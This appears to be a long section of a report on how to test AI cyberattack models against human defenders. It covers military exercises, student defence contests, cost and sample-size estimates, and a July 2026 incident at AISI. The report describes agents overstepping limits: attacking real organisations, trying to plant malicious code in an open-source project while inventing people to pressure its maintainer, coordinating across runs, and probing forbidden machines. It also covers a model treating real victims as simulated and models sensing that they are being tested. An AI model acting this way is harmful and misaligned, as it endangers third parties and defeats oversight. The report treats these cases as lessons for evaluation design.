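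The teams vary widely in experience by design. The Royal Corps of Signals describes experienced soldiers working beside junior officers and people fresh from training, and Garside adds that some teams were using a cyber range for the first time. A model that beats such a team may have succeeded because of its inexperienced members, so the result is a poor guide to how the model would do against a national cyber command. The organisers could record each person's experience beforehand and compare the results of stronger and weaker teams, since an average over all teams would hide the differences between them.

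Secrecy can help or hinder an evaluator. Cyber Coalition and Defence Cyber Marvel both used CR14, an Estonian range that can handle material up to the level of NATO Secret. But governments may not want an outsider to publish how their teams failed, and with 29 countries involved in Cyber Coalition, one objection might be enough to hold up a report. The Royal Corps of Signals names the top three teams at Defence Cyber Marvel, but an evaluator needs the other teams' results just as much.

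The AI company also has to protect its unreleased model, and vetting six hired analysts is easier than vetting everyone at a military exercise. Hundreds of people from dozens of governments would see the model at work with its cyber safeguards switched off, and the industry partners might include some of the company's customers or competitors.

Network isolation is also an obstacle. The automation company Tines says the part of Defence Cyber Marvel where it installed its software was air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra normally runs on its developer's servers, so an attacker inside an air-gapped network couldn't reach it. Organisers can evidently arrange access when they want to, since other parts of the exercise ran on Amazon's cloud and Crossed Swords connected Daybreak to its technical environment.

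Finally, an exercise is hard to repeat. By the end of the week the teams know the network, and they then go home. The next edition will also differ. CCDCOE introduced a cloud-based infrastructure and new scoring in 2025, then added an election system in 2026. If one model failed against the blue teams in 2025 and its successor won in 2026, the difference could be due to changes in the network or scoring as well as the model.

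### Many teams at once

An exercise can make up for its lack of repeated trials by including many teams. In the invented example of the previous section, twelve teams with one trial each gave a typical error of 14 percentage points in the estimated success rate. With 16 teams, as at Locked Shields, the error would fall to 12.5 points, and with 40, as at Defence Cyber Marvel, to 8.

The invented example chooses its teams at random from all security teams, but nobody chooses military teams that way. Forty military teams would give a good estimate of how the model does against teams that attend such exercises, but that estimate would not show whether a hospital's SOC would do better or worse.

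With 40 teams, an evaluator could also compare the model with human attackers. The organisers could randomly assign 20 teams to face the model and 20 to face a human red team, with the same starting point and goal. Under the same invented assumptions, the typical error in the difference between the two success rates would be about 16 percentage points, so the gap would need to be about 30 points to be convincing. This comparison would cost a private evaluator several times as much as model usage did in the whole AISI test, but at an exercise both kinds of attacker can share the same defenders, network and scorers.

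Unlike six strangers hired for a weekend, the defenders also have a chain of command, and many know one another from their unit. But they are not quite intact teams. A British team usually joins two units, 21 Signal Regiment came second at Defence Cyber Marvel alongside a Ukrainian team, and the Maryland airmen at Locked Shields reinforced teams from Virginia, Finland and Estonia. These teams have to agree during the first day who may disconnect which systems. This is more like an emergency where outside help arrives than an ordinary night in a SOC.

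These exercises put defenders under more realistic pressure than an empty test range does. Pihelgas describes teams deciding which tasks to postpone while the red team kept attacking, and learning to avoid causing outages themselves. At Defence Cyber Marvel, the monitoring system took in up to 800,000 events a second across all teams, or about 20,000 per team.

The exercise infrastructure already exists, so the evaluator doesn't have to spend months building it. Elastic set up the teams' workspaces with code, so that each team got the same tools and could see only its own data. On the second day, changing one setting gave every team access to a second network. An evaluator could also copy the exercise network this way and run the model on it without defenders, to see how much difference the blue teams had made. That run would cost the model usage and some computing.

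Pihelgas argues that data logged during a two-day exercise can support training and research for months, since it shows real decisions by defenders. A recording from 40 teams would show 40 different reactions to one attacker. An evaluator would have to ask for a copy before the exercise starts, because the data may not be kept long. At Defence Cyber Marvel, Elastic set its system to delete the data after ten days.

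## Student teams and volunteers: evidence from competitions and classroom experiments

Universities, like armed forces, send teams to defend networks on fixed dates every year. Student contests are smaller than military exercises but much more open: the organisers publish their rules and rankings, and an AI company has already entered its model in several of these contests.

### The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition

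The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is an American contest that the University of Texas at San Antonio first hosted in 2005. Each team takes over the network of an imaginary company and tries to keep it running while professional penetration testers try to break in. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rulebook, allows a roster of 12 full-time students, of whom eight play and at most two can be graduate students. A staff member from the team's university coaches them but can't advise them once play begins, even overnight.

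A team earns points for keeping services such as email and web shops available, and for completing business tasks that arrive throughout the day. It loses points when the red team gets in, though a thorough incident report can reduce the penalty. The rules ban tools that deliberately break the company's systems, for example by cutting every outgoing connection after 30 seconds. An evaluator could copy these rules to stop a defender panel from winning by switching the network off.

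The season starts with winter qualifiers, followed by regional contests in March and a national final, held on 24 and 25 April in 2026. Nine regional winners and one runner-up reach the final. According to NCCDC, 202 teams and 1,820 students took part in 2025.

The final lasts 16 hours over two days, so a team of eight students works 128 defender-hours. Three hired analysts would work the same total defending against GPT-6 Astra in a run of median length. The ten student teams together provide 1,280 defender-hours, enough for 27 trials against GPT-6.2 Astra with three defenders each. About half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would fit into the final if the organisers froze the network overnight.

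Unlike SOC analysts, who mostly watch a network that nobody seems to be attacking, the students know that professionals will attack from the first minute, and they spend much of the contest repairing an insecure network. A CCDC team therefore provides better evidence about how defenders hold off an attacker they expect than about whether they would notice a quiet one.

### Donors, sponsors and free labour

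Donors fund the whole programme. Sponsorship packages for the 2026 virtual final cost from $4,000 to $40,000. Benefits include publicity, access to the CVs of students who agree to share them, and places for sponsors' staff on the red team and on the white team, which judges. An AI company that sponsored a contest and also entered a model would have to give up those places, because its employees could otherwise end up scoring its product.

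Companies also lend staff. The defence contractor Raytheon supplied about 30 employees to act as judges, customers and executives at the 2023 final (CIAS, *Stanford University wins 2023 National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition*, 2023). In 2025 another contractor, Nightwing, sent more than 20 people, including some of the attackers (CIAS, *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*). If 30 volunteers each work all 16 hours, their time is worth about $43,700 at the $91 employee rate, which is more than the largest sponsorship package costs.

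The red team members are also volunteers. Qweary (2026), one of the attackers, writes in the blog post *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that about 30 people attacked in the 2026 final, with two to four assigned to each blue team. Qweary was asked on 13 April to keep the dates free and on 19 April to join, five days before the event began. The organisers already knew whom to call, as Qweary had attacked at two regional contests that spring. An evaluator without such contacts might take longer to find defenders.

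An AI attacker would be cheap by comparison. One median GPT-6.2 Astra run against each of the ten student teams would cost about $1,700 in model usage. It might also help organisers who are short of red teamers.

### Claude as a defender in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven hacking competitions, including two CCDC events in the Western region in which it was the defender. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour online qualifier in February and 6th of 9 in the two-day regional contest in March.

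Anthropic reports that in the qualifier the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. At the regional contest, Claude did not have to protect physical devices, such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the students' equipment. Both differences favoured Claude, so its rankings probably overstate how well it defended. Claude also had disadvantages. In the qualifier, the researchers had accidentally given it an outdated tool for running commands. At the regional contest, it could not log on to one server because the login screen showed every visitor an animated aquarium, whose text filled the model's working memory.

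The uneven attack is the more serious problem for comparing defenders. A team's rank depends on both how well it defended and how hard the red team tried, and nobody measured the red team's effort. An evaluator using a student contest would need each team to face the same attacker for the same length of time. This is easier to arrange with an AI attacker than with a human red team, because every team can face the same model with the same instructions and token budget.

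### AI attackers against students in 2026

A year later, AI agents attacked student teams as well. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, Qweary (2026) reports building a set of Claude agents that some of the red team used at the Western regional contest on 27 and 28 March. A person chose the target and the aim, then decided how much freedom to give the agents. Anthropic also fielded a blue team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which finished fifth of nine.

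Eight student volunteers on the red team allowed a rough comparison, since four used the agents and four did not. Qweary calls the difference in output "immense" but gives no scores for either group. Qweary's own findings rose from between 5 and 10 per event to more than 30 on the first day, but at a different event. This evidence is weak because it comes from the tool's inventor and a handful of people who were helping one another. The red team's leader could also raise or lower the pressure on particular blue teams during the contest, which suits teaching but makes their results hard to compare.

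The national final also set AI agents against student teams. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the security engineer Dan Borges directing agents against one of the teams. The agents spread malware across several dozen machines while he planned his next step. One agent also installed the malware on Borges's own computer because it had decided that this was a good way to study the program.

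Two of the red teamers used Claude Code against Anthropic's defending agents, and sometimes left it running while they went out for lunch. The AI blue team came seventh of 11, behind six student teams. But it faced different attackers, using different methods, than the other teams did, so the ranking doesn't establish that Claude defended worse than the sixth-placed team or better than the eighth.

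No student team in either contest faced an AI model working alone, the way AISI's models worked on Zero Energy. Neither account gives a success rate for AI attackers against students, or a comparison with an undefended copy of the network. Claude also refused to help several attackers with parts of the attack, especially on the simulated water plant, and Anthropic briefly flagged Qweary's account for breaking its terms. An evaluator using a model with its safeguards switched off would have a stronger attacker than these students faced.

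At the regional contest, the AI defenders began probing the red team's machines, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to step in. A student contest that admits an autonomous AI attacker would need exercise control staff who can stop it quickly.

### Volunteers and fixed puzzles

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held an event called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Teams had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Registrations came from 1,337 human-only teams and 156 teams with AI agents. The published analysis covers only the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge.

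Overall, the AI-agent teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. People oversaw the AI teams, so the contest compared people using AI agents with people working without them.

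For staffing, the turnout matters more than the scores. Nearly a thousand teams took part, but they could start on Friday night or Sunday morning, since the challenges stayed the same until someone opened them. A team could also quit after an hour without affecting anyone else. In a defended trial, the attacker acts whether or not anyone is watching, so a defender who leaves at 2 a.m. changes the result.

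Puzzle competitions also attract more students than live-defence competitions. According to Cisneros-Lunsford (2026), more than 6,000 students from 533 schools entered the National Security Agency's 2025 Codebreaker Challenge, which tests code analysis and cryptography. That is over three times as many as competed in CCDC that year.

Some volunteers sign up for live defence. In Pros versus Joes, a game at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, ordinary attendees (the Joes) form teams under experienced captains and defend their networks against professional attackers. The players are already at the conference and have set the time aside, which solves the two hardest problems in recruiting volunteers. But the game has room for only a few teams and can be played only during the conference. An AI attacker would fit better into the first day, when the Joes only defend. On the second day the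 teams may also attack one another, so it would be hard to tell which damage the AI had done.

Evaluators who recruit volunteers now should also expect some of them to bring AI agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one registered agent, so a volunteer panel without AI tools would be unlike many of the strongest amateur teams. If the panel does use AI tools, the evaluator would need to keep the same record of its software as for a military panel.

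### Six nodes and forty rounds

Simplifying the defender's task makes it much easier to recruit people. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) turned network defence into a game that takes less than eight minutes on average. They recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 80 finished. All said they worked in software or IT services.

The network had six nodes, each holding a different amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one node to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attacker captured the node only if the player had left it unprotected. The attacker was a small program that learned from its own rewards which nodes were worth attacking. It chose at random an average of 66% of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. It was not a language model and could only pick nodes.

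Half of the workers who played saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts of where the attacker would probably go next. The forecasts made no reliable difference. Workers who saw them protected an average of 85.9% of the data, compared with 85.3% for those who didn't (*p* = 0.33). The workers chose which version to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

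Players were more likely to protect the same node again after a success than after a failure. With the forecasts on screen, they returned to a node 36% of the time after it had held and 13% after it had fallen, compared with 17% for a player choosing at random. The automated defenders did not show this pattern. In the last ten rounds, both human groups protected slightly more data than the automated defenders, but the scores overlapped, and Aref and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

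Skill could change the score only slightly. A player can lose at most one node per round, so if all six nodes held equal amounts of data, even the worst possible player would protect 83% of it. A player choosing at random would match the attacker's choice one time in six and protect 1 − (5/6 × 1/6) = 86% on average. The real nodes held unequal amounts, so random play may have protected less in this game, but an average of 85.9% still doesn't prove that the players defended well.

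The experiment used about 9.3 defender-hours, a fifth of what three analysts would spend on one median GPT-6.2 Astra run. Each participant who finished earned $3 to $5, depending on their score, which came to between $23 and $48 an hour. Pay for all 80 of them was at most $400 before the website's fees. Both versions of the game were posted and completed within an hour on a single morning.

| Event | What people did | When they had to do it | Turnout |
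|---|---|---|---|
| Six-node game | Chose one node to protect, 40 times | A few minutes, one morning | 83 people, 80 finished |
| PicoCTF 2025 | Solved puzzles of rising difficulty | Any time in ten days | 10,460 teams, 6,533 solved at least one |
| NeuroGrid | Solved attack challenges | Any time in 72 hours | 1,337 human teams, 958 attempted at least one |
| CCDC final 2026 | Defended a company network | Two fixed days | 10 student teams of eight |

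The six-node game could recruit a large pool of players because it left out alerts, shifts and tools, which make up most of an analyst's job. Players also learned after every round where the attacker had struck, which a SOC often never finds out. The game can show how people divide their attention under repeated attack, but not whether they would find an intruder.

Aref and colleagues suggest repeating the study with SOC analysts or people trained on a cyber range. To detect a small effect, they would need about 350 people in two equal groups. That is more than the Tularosa and RAND studies had combined, so it might be hard to recruit enough professionals even for an eight-minute task.

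### Students in place of professionals

Software security researchers have long used students because working developers are expensive and hard to recruit. Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students*, tested this practice by giving company developers a password-storage task that students and freelancers had already done. The company developers performed better, so the students' scores would have been a poor estimate of how securely professionals write code. But the experimental conditions affected all the groups similarly. For example, explicitly asking for secure storage helped both students and professionals.

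If defence worked the same way, a student panel could show which of two models is harder to stop, but not how often a real SOC would stop either. Suppose professionals stop an older model in 80% of trials and a newer one in 40%, while students stop them in 40% and 10%. Both panels would find the newer model harder to stop. But the gap is smaller with students, so an evaluator would need about 29 trials per model to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with about 20 with professionals. Because of the extra trials, cheaper defenders can save less money than their hourly rate suggests.

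Student panels might also rank models differently than professionals would. If a noisy model and a quiet one both got past students who read alerts slowly, the student panel would score them equally, even if professionals would catch the noisy one every time. The password study can't rule this out, because its participants weren't working against an opponent trying to evade them.

Reading alerts is closer to a defender's job. In *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) compared people with and without security knowledge on a simplified detection system. Those with knowledge were better at recognising malicious events and less likely to raise false alarms. Their advantage was smaller when they had to judge whether a whole sequence of events amounted to an attack, and the researchers concluded that people also need to know the particular network.

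That conclusion is somewhat encouraging for student panels. Professionals don't know the test range either, so the gap between them and students might be smaller there than in the professionals' own SOC. This is a guess, but an evaluator could check it by giving both groups the same recorded attack before paying for live trials.

No attacker responded to the participants' actions in either experiment. Participants also never had to disable an account without halting the payroll, or explain a half-finished investigation to the next shift. Students may be worse at these tasks than at reading logs, or they may be better at them than a hired panel of strangers, since a CCDC team has practised together for months.

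Experience also varies within student teams. The University of Central Florida's 2026 roster included second-year students, a master's student and a prelaw senior (UCF, 2026). The Mid-Atlantic regional contest requires only one semester of networking or security classes (MACCDC's *2025 Mid Atlantic Qualifier Team Packet*). An evaluator who reports only "eight students" therefore tells readers very little about the panel's experience.

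### The costs behind a free panel

Coaching and practice take more hours than the contest. The San Antonio team trained for months, with "countless practices and mock competitions", according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). Two alternates attended all of the training. If 12 students practise five hours a week for 20 weeks, they spend a combined 1,200 hours preparing for a final that takes 128. An evaluator who borrows a trained team does not pay for those hours, but one who recruits eight students from a class must pay for some training or accept a weaker panel.

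Travel costs are easier to avoid. Flying eight students and a coach to a range might cost $6,300, assuming $700 each, which is more than three analysts cost for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run. Students can compete from their own campuses instead, as they did in the 2026 final, but CCDC then requires at least one judge from outside the university at each site throughout the competition. Ten teams competing for 16 hours would need at least 160 judge-hours, which would cost about $14,600 at the employee rate if nobody volunteers.

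Prizes can be small. Anthropic funded awards of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 in the high-school division of the 2026 iCTF (UCSB, *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026*, 2026). The $6,000 total is close to what a median trial costs with the evaluator's own analysts. However, only the winners receive money, so a team that falls behind on the first day has less reason to stay alert on the second.

No-shows are a bigger problem with volunteers than with student teams. At NeuroGrid, 28% of registered human teams never attempted a challenge. If each volunteer had the same 28% chance of not turning up, an evaluator who booked three people for three seats would fill all of them only 37% of the time. Booking five would raise that to 86%, and booking six to 94%. People who have agreed to a particular shift probably miss it less often than people who have only registered. CCDC handles the same problem with four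 spare places on each roster, but the roster locks after a team's first event, so a coach can't replace a fifth absentee.

Ethics review takes staff time even for a harmless game. The six-node experiment needed approval from a university board and each player's consent, and its researchers withheld the raw session records under the terms of the approval. An evaluator who wants to publish logs of student defenders should ask for permission at the start. Consent also has to cover what students type into AI assistants. At the Western regional contest, a red teamer copied all of the student teams' conversations with Claude. Students may find it hard to refuse a lecturer who picks the team or gives credit for taking part, so somebody else should collect their consent.

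Student teams are available only for parts of the year, and there may be none to ask in the summer or during exams. CCDC runs from winter to April. Another contest, CyberForce, took place on 13 and 14 November 2026 with 96 teams from 75 colleges, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Blue Team at Purdue wins DOE 2026 CyberForce Competition* (2026). AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on the day CyberForce began, but the model was secret, so it could not have been connected to the contest or shown to the students.

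For the 2026 regional contest, Anthropic gave each student team $100 in Claude usage and logged the sponsored accounts on both sides. Qweary noted that red-team volunteers were producing the kind of data Anthropic would want, for free. At another regional contest, two volunteers paid for Claude subscriptions with their own credit cards so that they could use Qweary's tool, which made Qweary uncomfortable.

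Qweary estimates about six players a team, so the eight student teams had about 48 members, who worked at least 768 hours in total over the two days. The $800 in usage credits comes to about a dollar an hour. That rate makes the arrangement look less fair than it was, because the students had come to compete and would have defended their networks anyway. They also benefit from competing. In a survey of 2024 competitors, 31% said they had got an internship or job and 78% had put the contest on their CV, though strong students might have found work without it.

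The case for paying students is much stronger when the evaluator adds work, such as an extra day of trials for a company's unreleased model. Analysts charge for such work, and the contest's usual rewards would not cover it. At $25 an hour, near the bottom of what players earned for the six-node game, eight students would cost $3,080 for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run, compared with $4,200 for three of the evaluator's own analysts. A smaller student panel would be cheaper, but it would break up the team whose months of practice made it worth hiring.

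## How budget, calendar and access decide which models are tested and how often

By the estimate above, a trial of GPT-6.2 Astra against three of the evaluator's own analysts costs about $5,800, and a useful test needs a series of trials. The evaluator has to pay for the whole series, fit it into the time the model is available, and get permission for the defenders to see the model.

### What $250,000 pays for

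Suppose an evaluator has $250,000 a year for trials, already owns a range, and gives each model ten trials. Each trial lasts 15.4 hours and uses $168 of model time, the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. One staff member at $91 an hour runs exercise control whenever a hired, student or volunteer panel is on watch. A new panel defends against each model, so no panel carries lessons from one model to the next. The last column of the table lists further assumptions that apply to only one kind of defender.

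| Defenders | Ten trials of one model | Models | Trials | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,680 | 148 | 1,480 | Software does the scoring |
| AI agents | $3,360 | 74 | 740 | The defender uses as many tokens as the attacker |
| Three of the evaluator's own analysts | $62,400 | 4 | 40 | $91 an hour, one day's training for six people |
| Three outside analysts | $107,600 | 2 | 20 | $180 an hour, one day's training for six people |
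| Eight paid students | $49,700 | 5 | 50 | $25 an hour, one day's training for 16 people |
| Three volunteers | $21,700 | 11 | 110 | No wages, $6,000 in prizes per model, no training, no dropouts |
| One military exercise with 40 teams | $5,300 | 4 | 40 | Governments pay the defenders and exercise control, and one engineer spends four weeks connecting the model |

With the evaluator's own analysts as defenders, the budget covers tests of four models and leaves $400, so almost any overlooked cost would mean testing one fewer. If vetting and scheduling take ten staff hours for each of the six defenders, the budget covers three models. If the evaluator also has to build the range, and one person does it in five months for $80,000, the budget covers two.

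Slow models use up the budget much faster. Ten trials of GPT-6 Astra, with its median of 42.6 hours, would cost about $165,600 with the evaluator's own analysts, so the budget would pay for only one such series.

In this example, students are paid about a quarter of an analyst's hourly cost, but there are eight of them, so using them lets the budget cover only one more model. Volunteers appear to save money, but their shifts would be hard to fill, because testing eleven models would take 660 shifts, many of them at night.

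An evaluator using the military exercise would have about $229,000 left over, because it could not buy a second Defence Cyber Marvel in the same year. If the evaluator had to pay the soldiers and exercise control staff $500 per person per day, a two-day trial against one team of 20 would cost about $35,000, and the budget would cover seven trials.

Tests without human defenders can also be expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, notes that several AI agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on the ExploitBench benchmark, not counting engineers' time. At that price, running the model starts to cost about as much as a human panel.

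### What ten trials can show

AISI usually runs ten trials on each leading model, which leaves a wide margin of error. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that on The Last Ones, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. By Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. The intervals overlap heavily, and if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

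Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side of 30% takes about 80 trials. Without defenders, 80 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost around $13,000, but with three of the evaluator's own analysts on watch they would cost over $460,000. An evaluator who spent the whole $250,000 on one model could afford about 40 trials, and 12 successes in 40 would give an interval of 18% to 45%. That interval would apply only to the panel that took part, because more trials with one team can't be used to estimate how other teams would perform.

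Ten runs with a defender panel and ten without can be enough to conclude, with some confidence, that the panel made a difference, but not to estimate how big a difference. If a model succeeds in all ten undefended runs and in three of the ten defended ones, chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand.

A perfect defensive record can mislead for the same reason an attacker's perfect score can. A panel that stops all ten attacks may be facing a model that would beat it one time in four over a longer series.

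An evaluator can save money by stopping early when the answer is already clear. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. A panel series might likewise end after five trials if the model wins them all, since five wins out of five make a true win rate below about 55% unlikely. That would save the other five trials, or $29,000. The evaluator has to fix the rule beforehand, and would save less if the analysts' contract guarantees them all ten trials.

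### One panel against the release calendar

AISI ran 12 trials of GPT-6.2 Astra. At 15.4 hours each, they total 185 hours, which would take one panel working eight hours a day about 23 working days, provided the evaluator can pause the attack overnight. The 11 completed GPT-6 Astra runs, at 42.6 hours each, would take the same panel about 59 working days.

AISI had only four days, 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, Diario TI reports. One panel could have watched two median runs in that time. If it had continued, it would have finished the twelfth run on 10 December, nine days after AISI published its results.

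The slower model takes longer to test. If a panel had begun testing GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the model's release over hacking concerns, the panel would have finished on 20 November, assuming no public holidays. GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced the model just before then.

How long a result stays current depends on how long the tested model keeps the lead. Assuming a model typically leads for seven weeks, one panel has 35 working days, or 280 hours, and could fit in 18 trials of median length with GPT-6.2 Astra or six with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's releases aren't much further apart than seven weeks: GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. With several companies competing, the lead could change more often than that.

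Yearly exercises are even harder to line up with a model launch. The six military exercises in the earlier table cover about 39 days of the year, counting overlapping days once. A four-day access period at a random time of year would have about a 15% chance of overlapping an exercise by at least a day. An evaluator who wanted a particular exercise would wait six months on average. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the leading model would change three or four times during that wait.

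Ranges also take time to build. Engadget reports that Zero Energy took five months, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would crack it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a team built the power-grid networks for the Cyber Fortress 2025 exercise in under three months, for more than 200 simultaneous participants. AWS supplied the cloud, so it has a reason to make the work sound easy. Even three months is longer than the assumed seven weeks, so an evaluator has to build the range for models that don't exist yet.

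#### Parallel runs

Twelve copies of a model can attack twelve copies of the network at once, so the whole set takes about as long as its slowest run. A human panel can't be copied this way, so the calendar matters more for tests that use one.

If three people watched twelve networks, each would have four, and an alert in one would wait while the analyst dealt with another. The trials would then measure how a badly overloaded security operations center performs. They would also no longer be independent, because an analyst who spotted a trick in one network would look for it in the others.

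Twelve separate panels would solve both problems. The number of defender-hours wouldn't change, because each network must be monitored for the same number of hours whether the trials run together or in turn. But the cost of training would rise from $4,400 to $52,800, and the evaluator would need 72 people available in the same week. In return, it would learn how twelve teams perform instead of one, which is probably worth more than the extra training cost.

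Some test programmes are too large for human panels to cover. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs this summer. Watching each run for one hour would take one person 68 years of full-time work.

#### Pausing an attack overnight

The 23-day and 59-day figures depend on pausing runs. At eight hours a day, a median GPT-6.2 Astra run needs one overnight pause and a median GPT-6 Astra run needs five. To pause a run, the evaluator freezes the virtual machines and stops sending the model new turns. The effects on the result have only been inferred so far, and most of them favour the defenders.

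When a trial pauses overnight, the defenders sleep, discuss the case and get 16 hours of thinking time that the attacker doesn't. Pausing also removes the hours when a real SOC is weakest, so nobody has to judge a strange login at 4 a.m. An evaluator can limit the defenders' advantage by locking the logs overnight and asking the panel not to discuss the trial, but can't stop analysts from thinking about it.

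Freezing the machines may affect the attacker as well. If their clocks jump forward in the morning, login sessions expire and connections drop. A model might also notice the gap and conclude that it is in a test. This is plausible, because in April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

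Evaluators could cheaply test whether overnight pauses affect the attacking model by comparing runs without defenders. Ten paused runs and ten continuous ones would cost about $3,400 in model usage, and evaluators could look for a clear difference before hiring any analysts. Measuring how much a night's rest helps the defenders would require a few continuous trials with people on watch.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

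Panels are limited by access as well as by money and time, because not everyone can sit on one. After the summer of 2026, evaluators and AI companies had strong reasons to restrict who and what can access an unrestricted model.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

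In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

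The agents' internet connection was deliberate, so they hadn't broken out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the behavior, but it isn't the full explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Parallel runs are independent trials only if the agents can't reach one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. An evaluator who treats connected runs as separate evidence would overstate the precision of the result.

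AISI promised three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations: the tighter internet access and live monitoring described earlier, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, nine weeks after the alarm, AISI announced that it had made all three with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work. The delay was longer than the assumed seven-week lead. Some testing continued in the meantime, since AISI published a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

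In the same weeks, a configuration error at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The invented target's name happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website. Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and resumed them with stricter requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with its testing partners on scope, the lowering of safeguards, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

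#### What the controls imply for outside defenders

AISI's new controls concern the model and the network. The following points about how they would affect a panel of outsiders are inferences.

Each defended trial would probably need someone besides the panel to watch the attack and stop it at once if it left the range. Adding that person for 15.4 hours costs about $1,400. Combining the job with exercise control would save the money, but the person scoring the trial might then miss the moment to end it.

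Defenders who log in from home or a campus need a connection into the range, and each connection is a possible way out of it. An evaluator with tighter network rules might require defenders to work at its offices, which would be easy for its own analysts but expensive for a student team in another country.

The defenders could also become targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's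 analysis, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Because the defender is part of the exercise, a model has better grounds than usual for treating that person as a legitimate target. Sending the analyst a convincing message might even be acceptable inside the range, but not if it reached the analyst's own phone or employer. Telling the model that the defenders are real people evidently isn't enough protection, so the panel should use accounts and machines that exist only for the test.

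Finally, an evaluator may have to cancel trials. One that had booked outside analysts for August 2026 and had just suspended its trials might still have had to pay them.

### Who may watch a restricted model

An evaluator could avoid much of this by testing the public version of a model with its safeguards on, but the result would be a poor measure of the model's ability to attack. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel facing that version might see no attacks during its shift. To measure the model's ability, the evaluator needs the version with the safeguards off, which is never released to the public.

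Developers restrict access even to models they have released. OpenAI requires separate vetting for the cyber functions of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies. Kumari writes that the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that when it lifted them at the end of the month, Anthropic restored access for a limited group of approved American organisations. A panel from a company that already has access to a model might be the easiest to approve, since the company has passed the developer's checks.

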